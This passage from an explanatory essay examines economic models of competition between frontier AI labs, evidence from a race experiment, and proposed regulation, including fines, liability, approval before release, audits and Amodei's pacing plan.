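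| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | About 37 months | 33% |
| They ignore the danger to rivals, but speed does not help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, so the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the shared-risk problem first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, that average falls to 44 percent,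 and shared risk matters slightly more than the contest.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research. Gan then set the contest's strength to the value that made that choice rational, so the contest's large role comes mostly from the assumptions.

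Labs might also race because they think the danger is small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and shared risk alone would make labs spend at least half their computing on research, so no strength of contest fits the assumption. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates did not assume a takeoff at full speed.

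The common rule in this calculation is also extreme because it nearly halts research on stronger models, cutting it to 0.06 percent of computing power. It does not account for foreign competitors or for anything customers would gain from better AI. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

Kaplan's argument can be tested in the same model. If one lab slows to the common-rule pace on its own, its two rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, so slowing down alone does help. But the contest formula implies that the careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. Few companies would accept that loss for a benefit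 that goes mostly to others.

### What rivals can see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from this exchange and ask when companies could slow down without government help.

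*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms improving a technology that may cause a disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good. A firm can stop at any time but cannot start again. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, it is also possible that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

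Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is very low, both firms race until disaster occurs. When it is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, since each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop, and danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on how dangerous it is to race, which the model expresses as a single rate:

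- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both may race or both may keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, firms can agree to keep pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible in a worked example where the danger is 0.9. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing at once. That difference is enough to make the leader race. Greater danger makes cooperation easier because a firm loses its own future profits in a disaster. Companies that think the danger is low will therefore not slow down voluntarily, whatever the real danger is.

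AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. If rivals learn about a model only when it goes on sale, a firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before they respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at intermediate levels of danger, cooperation survives only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could shorten the delay by tracking its unreleased models.

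This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to rivals, so they can learn only who is stronger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and a firm that would like to cheat knows that its rival can retaliate. Real companies are in both situations. A report that a rival is close behind might tempt a leader to cut testing short, while proof that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace might reassure it. An evaluator could provide that proof without publishing how strong each company's models are.

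### What people did in a simulated race

All these models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online each played a company developing a technology, and the researchers analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs.

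In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the players split the prize if they tied. Players saw each other's previous choices, positions and earnings.

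Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It rose with the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development could expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

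The researchers registered two predictions before the experiment. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of each person's taste for risk to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Participants often chose unsafe development in every group, even the one with a 90 percent maximum. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it was not part of the registered comparison.

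In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe rather than safe. People who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

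Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations. Each choice depends on both players' earlier choices, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of a rival's last move.

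The most useful finding for AI companies is that people copied their rivals' risk-taking. Uber's 30-day rule made the same response a written policy. But the experiment cannot show that competition causes risk-taking, because every participant had a competitor. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm third parties, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful when their mistakes hurt strangers.

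### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Most leading labs publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will then add. Some of these frameworks let the lab do less if its rivals do less.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

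Anthropic's earlier policy had a comparable clause. It let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without them, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Under the February 2026 version, according to *TIME*, Anthropic promises to delay development if it both leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. A lab that believes it is slightly behind would not have to delay under this rule.

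Companies defend these clauses by arguing that one more unsafe AI system adds little danger once a rival has released one. This is often reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one chatbot gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for the danger that developers lose control of an AI system, because each lab's system can go wrong separately. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share of the danger, whatever its rivals have added.

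The clause's effect also depends on how precisely it is written. Two companies that each promise to stay stricter than the other cannot lower each other's standards. But a third company that has made no promise could lower the standards of both, which would let the least careful developer decide how careful the others must be. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival has lapsed. Participants in the experiment saw their rivals' choices exactly, but a company may have to rely on rumour or a competitor's published report.

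Such a clause could also discourage rivals from cutting corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms keep to a safe pace partly because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race. For that threat to work, a company has to state in advance what would trigger it and return to the stricter standard when its rival does. OpenAI's conditions partly meet the first requirement, but they include no promise to restore the old safeguards.

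### What each policy changes

Governments can try to change a lab's incentives in several ways, and each acts on a different part of the firm's calculation.

| Policy | What it changes for a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | The cost of breaking a rule and being caught | Often small compared with the value of leading |
| Liability | Whether the lab pays for harm to others | Limited by what the lab owns, and comes after the harm |
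| Approval before release | Whether the lab may sell an unsafe model | Does not cover models that the lab uses only internally |
| Audits | The chance that someone notices a skipped precaution | Leaves the reward for speed unchanged |
| Common rule | How much a lab gains by being faster than its rivals | Needs reliable checks and covers only the labs it binds |

Existing fines are modest. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much in less than 20 minutes at the rate of sales it reported in April 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or about 11 days' worth. A fine of that size might change a close decision about a safety test, but it would hardly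 deter a company that expected to win the market by skipping the test.

Liability can in principle do better, because the payment grows with the harm. Askell and colleagues explain that customers and courts normally push companies to make safe products. But customers cannot easily judge how safe an advanced AI system is, and companies lose little business for harming third parties, so much of the pressure has to come from the courts.

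### Why punishment may come too late

Liability works least well for the largest harms. Suppose skipping a test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and skipping the test causes an expected harm of $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can pay no more than that, so its expected payment is at most $500 million, one-twentieth of the expected harm, even if it is always caught and the courts take everything it owns.

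A worse catastrophe might leave no working court to take anything from the company. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* mainly interprets disaster as an event that no firm survives to earn profits. Regulators and the victims who would sue might not survive either. The threat of punishment afterwards gives a company no reason to be careful if it expects that nobody will be able to punish it.

Even guaranteed punishment might add little deterrence. In the race models, a catastrophe already wipes out every firm's future profits, and firms still race when the gain from leading is large enough or when they do not expect their rivals to stop. A court could not take more from them than that. It could threaten executives with prison, but a catastrophe that ended the company might well end their lives or careers too.

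Penalties can still work if they apply to the risky act rather than its outcome. A regulator that finds a skipped test can fine the company or halt its work before a disaster happens. This requires rules that specify which precautions a lab must take and inspectors who can detect violations. Smaller accidents would also give courts and regulators evidence to act on, but a small accident may not come before a large one.

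### Approval, audits and a common rule

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the most advanced AI models should have to go through technical tests, under rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic had supported state laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes such transparency as no longer enough.

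Requiring approval before release removes most of the benefit of skipping a test, because a lab cannot sell a model that hasn't passed. The drug industry's experience suggests that this requirement would stop open violations but that dishonest test data would remain a problem. Aviation and drug regulation also assume that the danger begins when customers get the product, whereas in both Gan's account and Fudenberg and Koh's, much of the danger comes from building a more capable system. A lab could use an unreleased model for its research for months without asking for approval. To cover that risk, a regulator would have to approve training or internal use as well.

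On 29 September 2026 six companies joined President Trump in signing an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

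Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. But if every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Labs would offset part of the improvement by racing harder, increasing their research on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent. Gan does not model the audits, which might discourage a lab from hiding a failed test even if they do not slow it down.

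Unlike the other policies, a rule that applies to every lab removes the advantage of cutting corners. If every lab waits two months, none of them loses its place. But a lab that secretly breaks the rule while the others wait gains at least as much as it would in an open race, so the rule depends on the kind of inspection that Fudenberg and Koh recommend.

Gan finds that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead by working faster. In practice, labs would delay publication or hold some findings back, and whatever they did publish would be available to foreign rivals and to anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

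### Amodei's proposal and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that he suggested the government should be able to block training or releases.

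The 60-to-90-day wait would cover internal use, which a rule requiring approval only before release would not. It would also give a company time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it influences its successor. At the pace METR measured, the wait is between half and four-fifths of the time it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double. Waiting that long would be a substantial sacrifice for one company acting alone, but a much smaller one if all companies waited. The wait is still far shorter than the 12-month delay that Gan's model allows in its limited version of a common rule, so on Gan's assumptions it would remove only part of the danger.

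Microsoft asked for binding rules before Amodei did. Askell and colleagues cite its 2018 call for laws on facial recognition, which it made because a company that paid for safeguards on its own might not recover the cost. Such a request makes sense for a company that wants to be careful but fears losing business to less careful rivals. It can also make sense for a company that wants to keep competitors out.

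David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. In September, he had already cast the alarm about AI as a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion that the companies may want to secure their market position and block new competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

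This objection has force because a rule that makes everyone wait equally tends to keep them in the same order. In Gan's model, equal delays leave each lab's odds of winning unchanged, which a lab that is ahead would welcome. But if only the strongest models have to wait, a weaker competitor can use those months to catch up, and the leader loses the most. Risk assessments and audits are more likely to protect large companies, because they cost small ones proportionately more. Congress could reduce that problem by applying them only to companies that spend heavily on training.

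Other leading companies have interests similar to Anthropic's, so their support is weak evidence that the plan would benefit the public. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders want labs to show that their safety measures work before building smarter systems. That would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug regulation does.

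The companies cannot simply agree to slow down. Antitrust law is largely meant to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they sell, and buyers of AI services could argue that a shared delay does that. Gan notes that the accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may also raise antitrust concerns. American law allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Gan thinks the authorities could treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

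A law requiring the wait would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such legislation has largely stalled in the United States, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The White House might still resist. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips.
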